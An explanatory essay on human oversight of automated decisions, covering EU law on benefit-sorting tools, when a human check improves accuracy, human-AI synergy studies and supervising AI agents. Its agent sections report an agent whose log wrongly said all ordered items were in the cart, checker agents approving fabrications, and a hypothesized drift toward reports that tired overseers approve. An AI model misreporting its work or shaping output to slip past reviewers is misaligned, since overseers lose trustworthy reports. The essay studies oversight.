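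Under the test of costs and losses, a credit score only informs the lender's decision, because the probability that someone will repay doesn't depend on what the lender stands to lose. The Court instead looked at how lenders used the score. This protects applicants better, but it means that a supplier may not know whether its product makes decisions until it knows what its customers do with the scores. The judgment also sets no percentage for "strongly". Even if decisions usually match the scores, that doesn't prove the lender relies on the scores, because a careful lender might reach the same decisions independently. A lender could measure the score's influence by having staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing it.

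The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. One of its high-risk uses is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. The system must also do one of the following:

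- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, reliability or behaviour.

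The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they indicate how authorities may apply these rules. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft interprets the exemptions narrowly and does not exempt any component of a larger system, including a system made up of AI agents, if the joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting a decision-making system into parts that seem harmless on their own. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

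Article 14 requires systems that remain high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Baum and Laux contrast this with Article 22, whose wording concerns only whether a person took part in the decision. An official who approves everything without reading it might satisfy that wording but would not provide effective oversight. Since the SCHUFA judgment, his involvement is also a weaker defence under Article 22.

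The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amends the AI Act and two product-safety laws, but not the GDPR. The duties for uses on the high-risk list, including benefits, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the draft guidelines, providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring the authorities' older systems into line. If software has sorted a person's claim, that person can already rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but not yet on Article 14 of the AI Act.

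The Omnibus keeps the exemption for preparatory systems but requires fewer details when they are registered. A supplier that relies on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database and document why the exemption applies before the system goes on the market. National authorities can ask to see this documentation.

### Sorting benefit claims

A benefits office that receives 1,000 claims a week might use a tool that only sorts them into piles, while an official reads and decides every claim. The tool's supplier calls it preparatory because it never recommends an answer, but whether that is right depends on how the tool sorts the claims.

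An AI system that separates housing claims from disability claims probably performs a narrow procedural task. The AI Act's introduction gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of such a task. A housing official who opens a misfiled disability claim can also easily notice the mistake and pass the claim on.

A tool that separates complete claims from incomplete ones is harder to classify. If an official writes to ask for the missing document, the tool has saved her some reading. But if the office's computer refuses every claim in the incomplete pile after 14 days without a reply, the sorting becomes a decision. If the tool overlooks a payslip that a claimant attached, she may lose her benefit without any official having read her file, and Article 22 would probably apply.

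The third version puts claims in a "check" pile if the claimant seems likely to be ineligible. If it estimates this from her finances or past behaviour, it is profiling her. The supplier then can't use the exemption, and the tool would count as high-risk even if an official reads the file carefully afterwards.

An office might also use a general-purpose chatbot for the sorting. The draft guidelines treat a supplier as intending high-risk uses if it presents such a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't clearly exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the supplier did exclude them, an office that adapts the chatbot to assess eligibility may take on the supplier's legal duties.

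### When preparation fixes the outcome

There is a reasonable case for treating preparatory tools as low-risk, because someone still reads the file and can correct mistakes. Sorting can also get straightforward claims paid sooner. If every filing tool counted as high-risk, offices might keep slower manual methods that lead to just as many mistakes. The meta-analysis also seems to support this case, because it found the clearest harm when automation began to select actions.

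Now suppose the third version of the tool puts 200 of the 1,000 claims in the check pile each week, and 140 of these are valid. Claimants in this pile have to send extra documents within two weeks, and some don't. Officials end up refusing 15% of the valid claims in the check pile, compared with 2% in the routine pile. If the pile itself causes the whole difference, the sorting causes officials to refuse about 18 extra valid claims a week, or nearly 950 a year. An official signed each refusal, and each refusal followed the rules because the documents had not arrived.

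These figures are invented, and in a real office the valid claims in the check pile might be harder to prove. The office can separate the two explanations by moving a random tenth of the check pile into the routine pile each week, without telling the officials which claims it has moved. If refusal rates for the moved claims and the rest of the check pile differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the pile each claim was placed in. This would show how much the tool decides, but the office would pay some invalid claims as a result.

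The meta-analysis measured how well people performed after automation had failed, so it doesn't settle this question. In the air traffic experiment, for instance, students could still see the aircraft on the map that the software failed to highlight. The benefits official, however, sees the claimant's file but not how she would have treated it in the other pile. Without that comparison, she sees no error to correct, just as people see none when a filter drops a report.

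EU lawmakers have acknowledged that tools outside the high-risk class can have such effects. In the Omnibus, they extended the right to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions, to systems that are not high-risk. Their example was eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can effectively prevent some groups from using public services. But Article 14's duty to provide for effective oversight does not cover these systems. A supplier that wrongly classifies a sorting tool as preparatory therefore also avoids the requirement to let someone check its sorting.

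Preparation is low-risk when every claim gets the same treatment whatever its pile, or when the office has the time and information to undo a wrong sort. But an office usually buys a sorting tool because it lacks the time to examine every claim equally. The person who sets the rule for the check pile therefore has more influence over many claimants than the official who signs their letters. Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as a way to control a system if the person who sets them can inspect the results and revise the limits. For the benefits office, that means giving a named manager the refusal rates for each pile and the power to change how claims are sorted.

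## Whether a human check improves the result

The official who signs every benefits letter is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The argument for her check has three premises and a conclusion:

1. She can spot the software's errors.
2. She acts on the errors she spots.
3. She corrects more decisions than she spoils.
4. Therefore, decisions are more accurate with her check than without it.

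An official who checks software's decisions can be good at spotting errors, act on every one she spots and still make the results worse, because she may also overturn decisions that were right. Whether she does more good than harm depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on her judgement.

### The override condition

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that she wrongly rejects. Her check improves accuracy if

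*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

Suppose the software decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. A human reviewer then corrects 40% of the 100 errors, which adds 40 right decisions, but overturns 5% of the 900 right decisions, which removes 45. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If she overturns only 3% of the right decisions, she removes 27 and accuracy rises to 91.3%.

When the software is more accurate, the official has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake. The official who raised accuracy from 90% to 91.3% would lower it from 98% to 95.9%. The table gives the share of right answers she can reject before her check lowers accuracy.

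| Software's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Right answers she can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 4.4% |
| 98% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 98% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 98% | 20% | 0.4% |

Even an official who corrected every error would do harm at 98% if she rejected 3% of the right answers.

She could override the software only when she is very sure, but then she would also correct fewer errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models this trade-off with normal distributions. In simplified notation, the probability that a checker misses an error is

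Φ(*a* − *d*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *a* is higher when the checker allows fewer false alarms, and *d* measures how clearly errors stand out to her. More skill or more inspection steps raise *d*. The model holds the false alarm rate fixed, because otherwise a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything.

An official who corrects 40% of errors and rejects 5% of right answers has a *d*, the measure of how well she tells the two apart, of about 1.39. If she could choose the strictness that gives the most accurate results, she would raise the accuracy of software that is right 90% of the time to about 90.9%. With software that is right 98% of the time, she would correct about four errors in 10,000 decisions and spoil about two right answers, so her check would make almost no difference. To improve on that software usefully, she needs a higher *d*, which requires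 more time, more training or information that the software lacks.

Errors may also become harder to spot as software improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on the false matches of commercial face recognition algorithms. Even untrained reviewers caught some. But at the strictest setting, which wrongly matches about one in 100,000 pairs of different people, reviewers detected less than half as many as at looser settings, presumably because the people in the remaining false matches looked most alike. Detection also varied between algorithms with similar accuracy, so a buyer can't tell from the accuracy figure how many errors the staff will catch. If the official's correction rate fell from 40% to 20%, she would be in the last row of the table, where she can reject only one right answer in 245.

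### Seven clinical studies

Stories about human checks tend to mention only the errors people caught. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study based on interviews in the UK public sector, describes a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment. She noticed that the summary described something completely different, which might have led to the wrong care plan. She caught that error, but we don't know how often her colleagues change summaries that were already right.

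*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives both counts for seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Two of the studies show why both counts matter. The percentages here are calculated from the published counts.

| | Knee scans | Videos of colorectal lesions |
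|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Clinicians alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| AI errors that clinicians corrected | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Right AI answers that they rejected | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |
| Clinicians with AI | 77% right | 80% right |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they also rejected a fifth of its right answers, so their check made the results worse.

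Campagner and colleagues use such counts to state when a person and an AI achieve synergy, meaning that together they do better than either alone. Two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient:

- The final decision is right when the AI was wrong more often than it is wrong when the AI was right.
- The final decision is right when the person was wrong more often than it is wrong when the person was right.

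The condition about the AI is the override condition reworded. The condition about the person makes the same comparison with her unaided judgement. Together they nearly restate the definition of synergy, but an organisation can use them to decide what to count.

A simpler test applies if the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision always follows their answer when they agree. Synergy then requires only that the person is right more than half the time when she keeps her own answer against the AI's. Radiologists who kept their own reading of a knee scan against the AI's were right in 202 of 440 cases (46%), so on average they would have done better to accept the AI's.

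In three of the seven studies, the clinicians achieved synergy, meaning they were more accurate with the AI than either was alone. In the other four, working with the AI made them more accurate than they had been alone but less accurate than the AI. They mostly lost accuracy in those four studies by relying on the AI too little. Campagner and colleagues counted 1,339 times when clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right, and only 169 when they gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. These counts don't fit the paper's description of the result as a "dominance trap", in which people rely on a strong AI so much that they stop correcting it. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have encouraged underreliance, but the studies did not test the opposite order.

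### The pooled evidence

Two meta-analyses cover many more tasks. They report their results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which the researchers call augmentation, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

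For judging a human check, that average matters less than whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the negative result mostly describes people making worse decisions than the AI would have made alone.

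One of the experiments shows both results with the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation in the meta-analysis, but it fits the override condition, since someone who is only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for overruling software that is right 73% of the time.

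The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They did better when people created text or images, for example, although that gain was not statistically significant by itself (*g* = 0.19).

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. AutoAnalysis, the automated review by Vaccaro and colleagues described above, covers only generative AI. As of October 26, 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If performance follows a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

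Only 54 experiments, which supplied 171 of the effect sizes, measured the AI alone. In these, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, *g* was −0.20. The loss has therefore persisted despite a change of technology, but its size is uncertain, and experiments that test the AI alone may differ from the rest.

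Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both measures. Providing explanations from the AI was associated with greater augmentation, whereas the 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations. These associations are exploratory because the researchers tested many overlapping features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests.

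Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular benefits office. The audits of the pipeline were too small to show how many experiments it missed or misread. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 estimate may be too high.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

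When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate comes from 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that gave feedback may explain the difference.

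If feedback does help, some overseers will benefit more than others because they get it sooner or more often. A radiologist may learn the result of a biopsy within days. A benefits official who wrongly refuses a claim learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals, and she may never learn of a claim she wrongly paid. The health officer gets only one outbreak season a year to learn from.

### When people and AI make different mistakes

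A human check can help only if the person is right in some cases where the AI is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Committees of three people answered 62.5% correctly without help, and the Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

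Always replacing the model's answers with people's would lower accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Accuracy would reach 78.0% if someone could always pick the right answer when either the people or the model had it, but it is hard to know which to pick. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods for choosing between the answers, mostly by how confident each side was. Even with the most successful rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sides.

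Help from the AI made people's mistakes more like its own. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a second condition, the model divided the task into parts. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the second method helped. The comparison was not a controlled test of assistance, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

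The results are also a reason to prefer a human checker to a second AI. People's errors correlated with the model's at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies. People who had not seen the AI's answers therefore had more to add than another model did.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine what an overseer can safely do when she doesn't know how accurate the AI is. They treat her judgement and the AI's as noisy measurements of the truth, and ask when some way of using the AI is guaranteed not to make her predictions worse and improves them in at least some cases. If she knows how both sets of errors behave, any new information in the AI's output is useful. If she doesn't, their main result is that such a rule exists only when

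γ < δ × *n*

Here γ is the largest possible covariance (a measure of how much two quantities vary together) between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's output and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in her judgements that is noise.

If the errors are uncorrelated or tend in opposite directions, the condition holds for any AI that is at all informative. Otherwise, the better she is, the less the errors can overlap before she loses the guarantee. If δ is 0.4, for example, γ has to be below 0.2 when half the variation in her judgements is noise, and below 0.08 when only a fifth is.

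Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that the people's errors were positively correlated with the models' errors. Telling the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder's guarantee concerns only doing better than the person alone, so it is weaker than synergy. An overseer may still gain from an AI without this guarantee, but she would need a record of past cases to find out.

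### Checks that protect the system

A human check that fails to improve decisions may do further harm by making the software look safe. Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

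He finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't do what the policies ask, since they defer to wrong outputs and tend to override right ones. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Second, the policies still promise protection, so they legitimise systems that governments should have fixed or rejected, and shift the blame for harm onto the officials who operate those systems.

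One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores from a program called COMPAS in sentencing. The court had doubts about the scores' accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with any problems. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so it has no purpose if it may only support decisions that judges would reach anyway.

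Another example is Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match. The police chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

Detroit also shows the limits of the override condition. Suppose a detective there rejects only a quarter of the false matches and wrongly rejects half of the true ones. Out of 100 matches, he corrects 24 errors and introduces two, so his check easily meets the condition. But 72 false matches remain, so even a check that greatly improves a system's results can be a poor reason for using the system.

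Clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven studies above, and Green's own article cites a study in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania. He therefore goes too far if he means that human checks don't work. His stronger point is that an agency should have to provide evidence that its oversight works. He proposes that it include this evidence in a written justification of both its use of an algorithm and its plan for oversight, and that the public be able to review and reject the plan before the agency starts.

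For the benefits office, that evidence would be the two rates in the override condition. The office could measure them by having officials decide past claims whose right answers are known, while seeing the software's output. If the software is right 98% of the time, the office needs about 5,000 claims to see how officials handle 100 errors. Planting extra errors would be quicker, but invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

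*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". By analogy with greenwashing, the paper uses "humanwashing" for language that presents a system as favourably as possible by mentioning a person without saying what that person does. The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A human supervisor can be part of that circuit. A system that refuses a loan has no such return path, so the phrase suggests a control that may not exist.

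They also argue that the law encourages vague claims of human involvement, because some GDPR rights apply only to solely automated decisions, although the SCHUFA judgment has narrowed that gap. Their objection to the metaphor is less useful than the questions they recommend asking: whether the person gives feedback while the system is learning or reviews its decisions, what effect the review should have, and whether anyone has measured that effect.

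In the 2024 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when the AI was better than they were (*g* = 0.74). The losses it reports are relative to the AI alone, so better software can improve the final decisions even when the human check removes part of the improvement. Wilson and colleagues misread this evidence in one place, where they cite the meta-analysis and write that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

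Many organisations also buy AI to save the time that a proper check would take. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that human review makes sense for narrow tools, since an officer can judge whether a tool's output fits what he knows of the case. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so he has to repeat the analysis to check it, and the department saves no time. This is too pessimistic where checking takes less time than doing the work. For example, an official can confirm an income figure in a minute by opening a payslip. The warning is fair for summaries of long files, because she would have to read the whole file to notice an omission.

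### What an accuracy score leaves out

People may want a human check for reasons such as accountability, even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility, so giving them a prominent part keeps someone answerable. In the Detroit case, however, the person nearest to the decision took the blame for a system that others had chosen. *Metis AI* (2026) holds that in socially sensitive tasks nobody can add accountability after an AI has produced a decision, so a person has to make the decision, with the AI as support. That would save the office much less time than having a person check the AI's decisions.

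A better argument for human review is contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that legitimacy involves more than correcting errors. Software might classify every benefit claim correctly under the rules and still leave claimants no way to object to a rule. Review by someone who always confirms the first decision would not be credible. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes what a credible review requires, including an impartial reviewer, a deadline, an explanation and a remedy.

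These arguments support appeals more than they support a signature on every letter, and appeals can also improve accuracy more. Suppose the software decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. Fifty claimants appeal, ten of whom got a wrong decision, so the error rate is 20% among appeals and 2% overall. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors she sees improves the results as long as she wrongly reverses fewer than 10% of the right decisions. If she reviewed all 1,000 claims, that limit would be 0.8%. Claimants may also bring documents that the software never had. But the ten errors that nobody appeals stay uncorrected, and Green points out that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal.

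Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the official who lowered accuracy from 90% to 89.5% was checking software whose 100 errors were 50 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful payments. She corrects 30 of the wrongful refusals and ten of the wrongful payments, but she also turns 45 correct refusals into payments. Wrongful refusals fall to 20, while wrongful payments rise to 85.

| | Software alone | With her check |
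|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongful payments | 50 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89.5% |

The human check prevented 30 wrongful refusals but added 35 wrongful payments. A wrongful refusal may leave a claimant unable to pay rent, and if the office considers it at least a fifth worse than a wrongful payment, the check is worth having. An office that looked only at accuracy would abolish the check because it adds five errors overall.

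## One system in all four roles

An AI agent can finish a whole piece of work before anyone sees a result, whereas the benefits official checks one decision at a time. Suppose the health officer asks an agent whether to buy extra vaccine this season, and 20 minutes later it returns a four-page report. The agent has searched for case reports, concluded that cases are rising in the north, estimated the probability of an outbreak at 0.35 and written an explanation that ends with a recommendation to buy.

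### Lost handovers

When separate people or programs did this work, each handed a result to the next. The officer saw a list of clinic reports, then a map of cases, then a probability. Even without studying the list closely, she might have noticed that only nine of the ten clinics had reported. With a single agent, these handovers happen inside the software. A log may still record them, but the agent continues whether or not anyone reads the log.

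The explanation also becomes a weaker check, because the agent that wrote it chose the evidence. Even if the explanation reflects the forecast faithfully and cites only real reports, it can leave out a report that the search missed.

An agent's account of its own actions can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a technology firm supervise an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was using it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, all three items were in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. The agent and its supervisor got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

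### Four steps at 95%

Suppose each of the agent's four steps is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the report. The probability of a sound report is then:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Now suppose that a check after each step catches and corrects 60% of the errors. Only 2% of steps remain wrong, so the probability rises to:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.4)⁴ = 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

This assumes that the checker never makes a correct result wrong. If she does so for 2% of correct results, the figure falls to 85%, and above about 3%, the checks do more harm than good. This is the override condition applied to each step.

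A single check of the finished report would do just as well if it also caught and corrected 60% of wrong reports, since 81% + 0.6 × 19% is about 93%. If it caught only 30%, the figure would be 87%. Checking between steps is therefore better only if errors are easier to notice or correct there, as they often are. For example, a reader can see that a list of nine clinics is one short, but can't tell from a paragraph about rising cases that a clinic is missing.

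In practice, some steps are more reliable than others. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) analysed 2,790 runs of research agents and found that retrieval steps were common but relatively low-risk, while steps that made decisions or produced the final answer had much higher error rates. But some less common errors were more closely associated with a failed run. They included missed checks, fixing on an early idea, and considering the wrong set of candidates, which happened mostly during retrieval. An organisation that checks only the steps where errors are most frequent could therefore miss some of the most damaging ones.

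### An early mistake that fits everything after it

The easiest way to check the steps is to have software compare each one with the step before, but this can miss an error carried through from the first step. With the batch of cases that a laboratory uploaded twice, the agent collects both copies, correctly calculates that the number of cases has risen, makes a reasonable forecast from the rise and cites the rise in its explanation. The software finds no discrepancy because each later step follows logically from the duplicated data.

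If such comparisons catch 60% of errors in analysing, forecasting and explaining but none in collecting, the probability of a sound report is 0.95 × 0.98³, or about 89%. Nearly half of the reports that are still wrong contain a collecting error. To catch the duplicated batch, someone has to check it against a source outside the chain, for example by ringing the laboratory.

Agents also fail to use contradictory evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced where errors entered long runs by AI agents. In 72% of failed runs, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases (about 63% of all failed runs) no agent acted on it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way this can happen. When sources conflict, a research agent may rely on one it found early or on the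 most prominent one, and repeat the unverified claim in its final report.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also classified 44 runs as verification failures, in which a checking agent approved something wrong. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handover in six, a misread observation in four and a defective instruction in two. These errors call for different checks. Tracing a case count to its source can expose a fabrication, but it may not reveal that the officer's original question was badly worded. Independent judges and a fresh look at the environment in which the agent had worked were the two kinds of control that could address most of the failures. A verifier with the same information as the worker adds little, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

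### Volume, speed and sustained review

A person could be the independent judge if she can follow what the system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make this very hard. An overseer would have to follow an agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other components, all produced faster than people can meaningfully review them. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". It also says that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs.

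This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its claims about volume and speed are mainly arguments from how agents work, and they are hard to dispute. Its claims about sustained review draw on experiments, reviews and personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were using AI to write, not overseeing it, so the study is weak evidence that overseeing an agent damages the ability to oversee.

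Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed reports that tired people approve. The loop is hypothetical, and they propose testing for it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseers tire.

Some of these concerns depend on how often a person reviews the system's work. An officer who approves one vaccine order a year will hardly suffer from approval fatigue, though she may lose the skill of estimating the risk herself. An official who reviews hundreds of claims a week faces both problems.

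The studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are more directly about reviewing agents, but they are small. In the second study, also with 12 people, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. In the third, another 12 people used a new interface that listed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

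Other new interfaces also save time. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's run 38% faster with the new interface than with an existing dashboard. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave 14 people interactive versions of the web pages behind an agent's answer. Someone who noticed that the agent had searched for the wrong place could change the place and see the right results. Checking took less time and effort this way. The design is promising because people check the answer against the pages instead of the agent's account of them.

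### Five conditions

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, list three preconditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening:

- the relevant information is available in time;
- the overseer notices it;
- she interprets it correctly;
- she has the authority, skill and willingness to act;
- an intervention exists that would address the risk at an acceptable cost.

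For the officer's agent, these conditions mean something different in each role.

| Role | What must be visible | Who can judge it | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Reports found, rejected and missing, with dates | Someone who knows which clinics should report | Add or remove a report and rerun the later steps |
| Analysing | The records and assumptions behind each conclusion | An epidemiologist with access to the data | Correct a record or change an assumption |
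| Forecasting | The exact question, the probability and the system's past record | The officer for the question; an auditor for the record | Reword the question, use the average rate of past outbreaks or suspend the system |
| Explaining | The inputs that changed the forecast, with links to them | Someone who can change an input and rerun the forecast | Set the explanation aside and open the records |

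A four-page report with a recommendation meets few of these conditions. The officer may see an inflated case count in it, but she can't see the duplicate batch that caused it, and she can only accept or reject the whole report.

The table also implies that the system needs more than one overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which uses results from many cases to redesign or retrain a system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The officer can question this week's report, but only an auditor with a long record of the forecasts can judge them. Dividing the work can also make responsibility diffuse, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. They also warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of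 several interacting agents, which may need limits that developers build in beforehand. For example, the department could make the agent unable to place orders itself.

### Judging first and separating the roles

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see an agent's. Researchers have tested this more than most of the other designs, and found that it slightly reduced overreliance but may also encourage underreliance.

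If the agent also collects the evidence, the officer has little on which to base her own judgement. She would need to see the case counts first, which restores one of the lost handovers. This adds only a few minutes to one vaccine order, but many hours of work when there are a thousand benefit claims a week.

Another option is to give each role to a separate system. This restores the handovers, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks what is handed over. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in the final reports of three research systems that divide their work among agents. The orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, was the source of 84.7% of the errors in one system, 52.6% in another and 100% in the third. Other agents also passed on mistakes they had received. One system's final reports sometimes cited an agent's notes instead of the source documents.

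Separate systems help most when one of them gathers its own evidence. A second forecaster that reads the same duplicated batch will probably repeat the mistake, and even models from different companies share many errors. A second search costs roughly as much as the first, and someone has to resolve any disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues apply a similar idea to people, recommending that nobody who benefits from an output's approval should oversee it.

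### Pausing between steps

An agent can also stop partway and ask the user to confirm its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, people typically confirmed the error, traced it back through the steps, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time.

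A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 steps of one minute each, a check takes three minutes and reveals any error, and the agent then repeats everything since the last check. If each step is right with probability *q* and the user checks every *k* steps, the expected time in minutes is:

(30/*k*) × (*k* + 3)/*q*ᵏ

| When the user checks | 5% of steps wrong | 1% of steps wrong |
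|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 154 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Every 15 steps | 78 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Every 6 steps | 61 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Every step | 126 minutes | 121 minutes |

A few pauses save more than an hour and a half with the less reliable agent, while the best schedule for the more reliable one saves three minutes and interrupts the user once.

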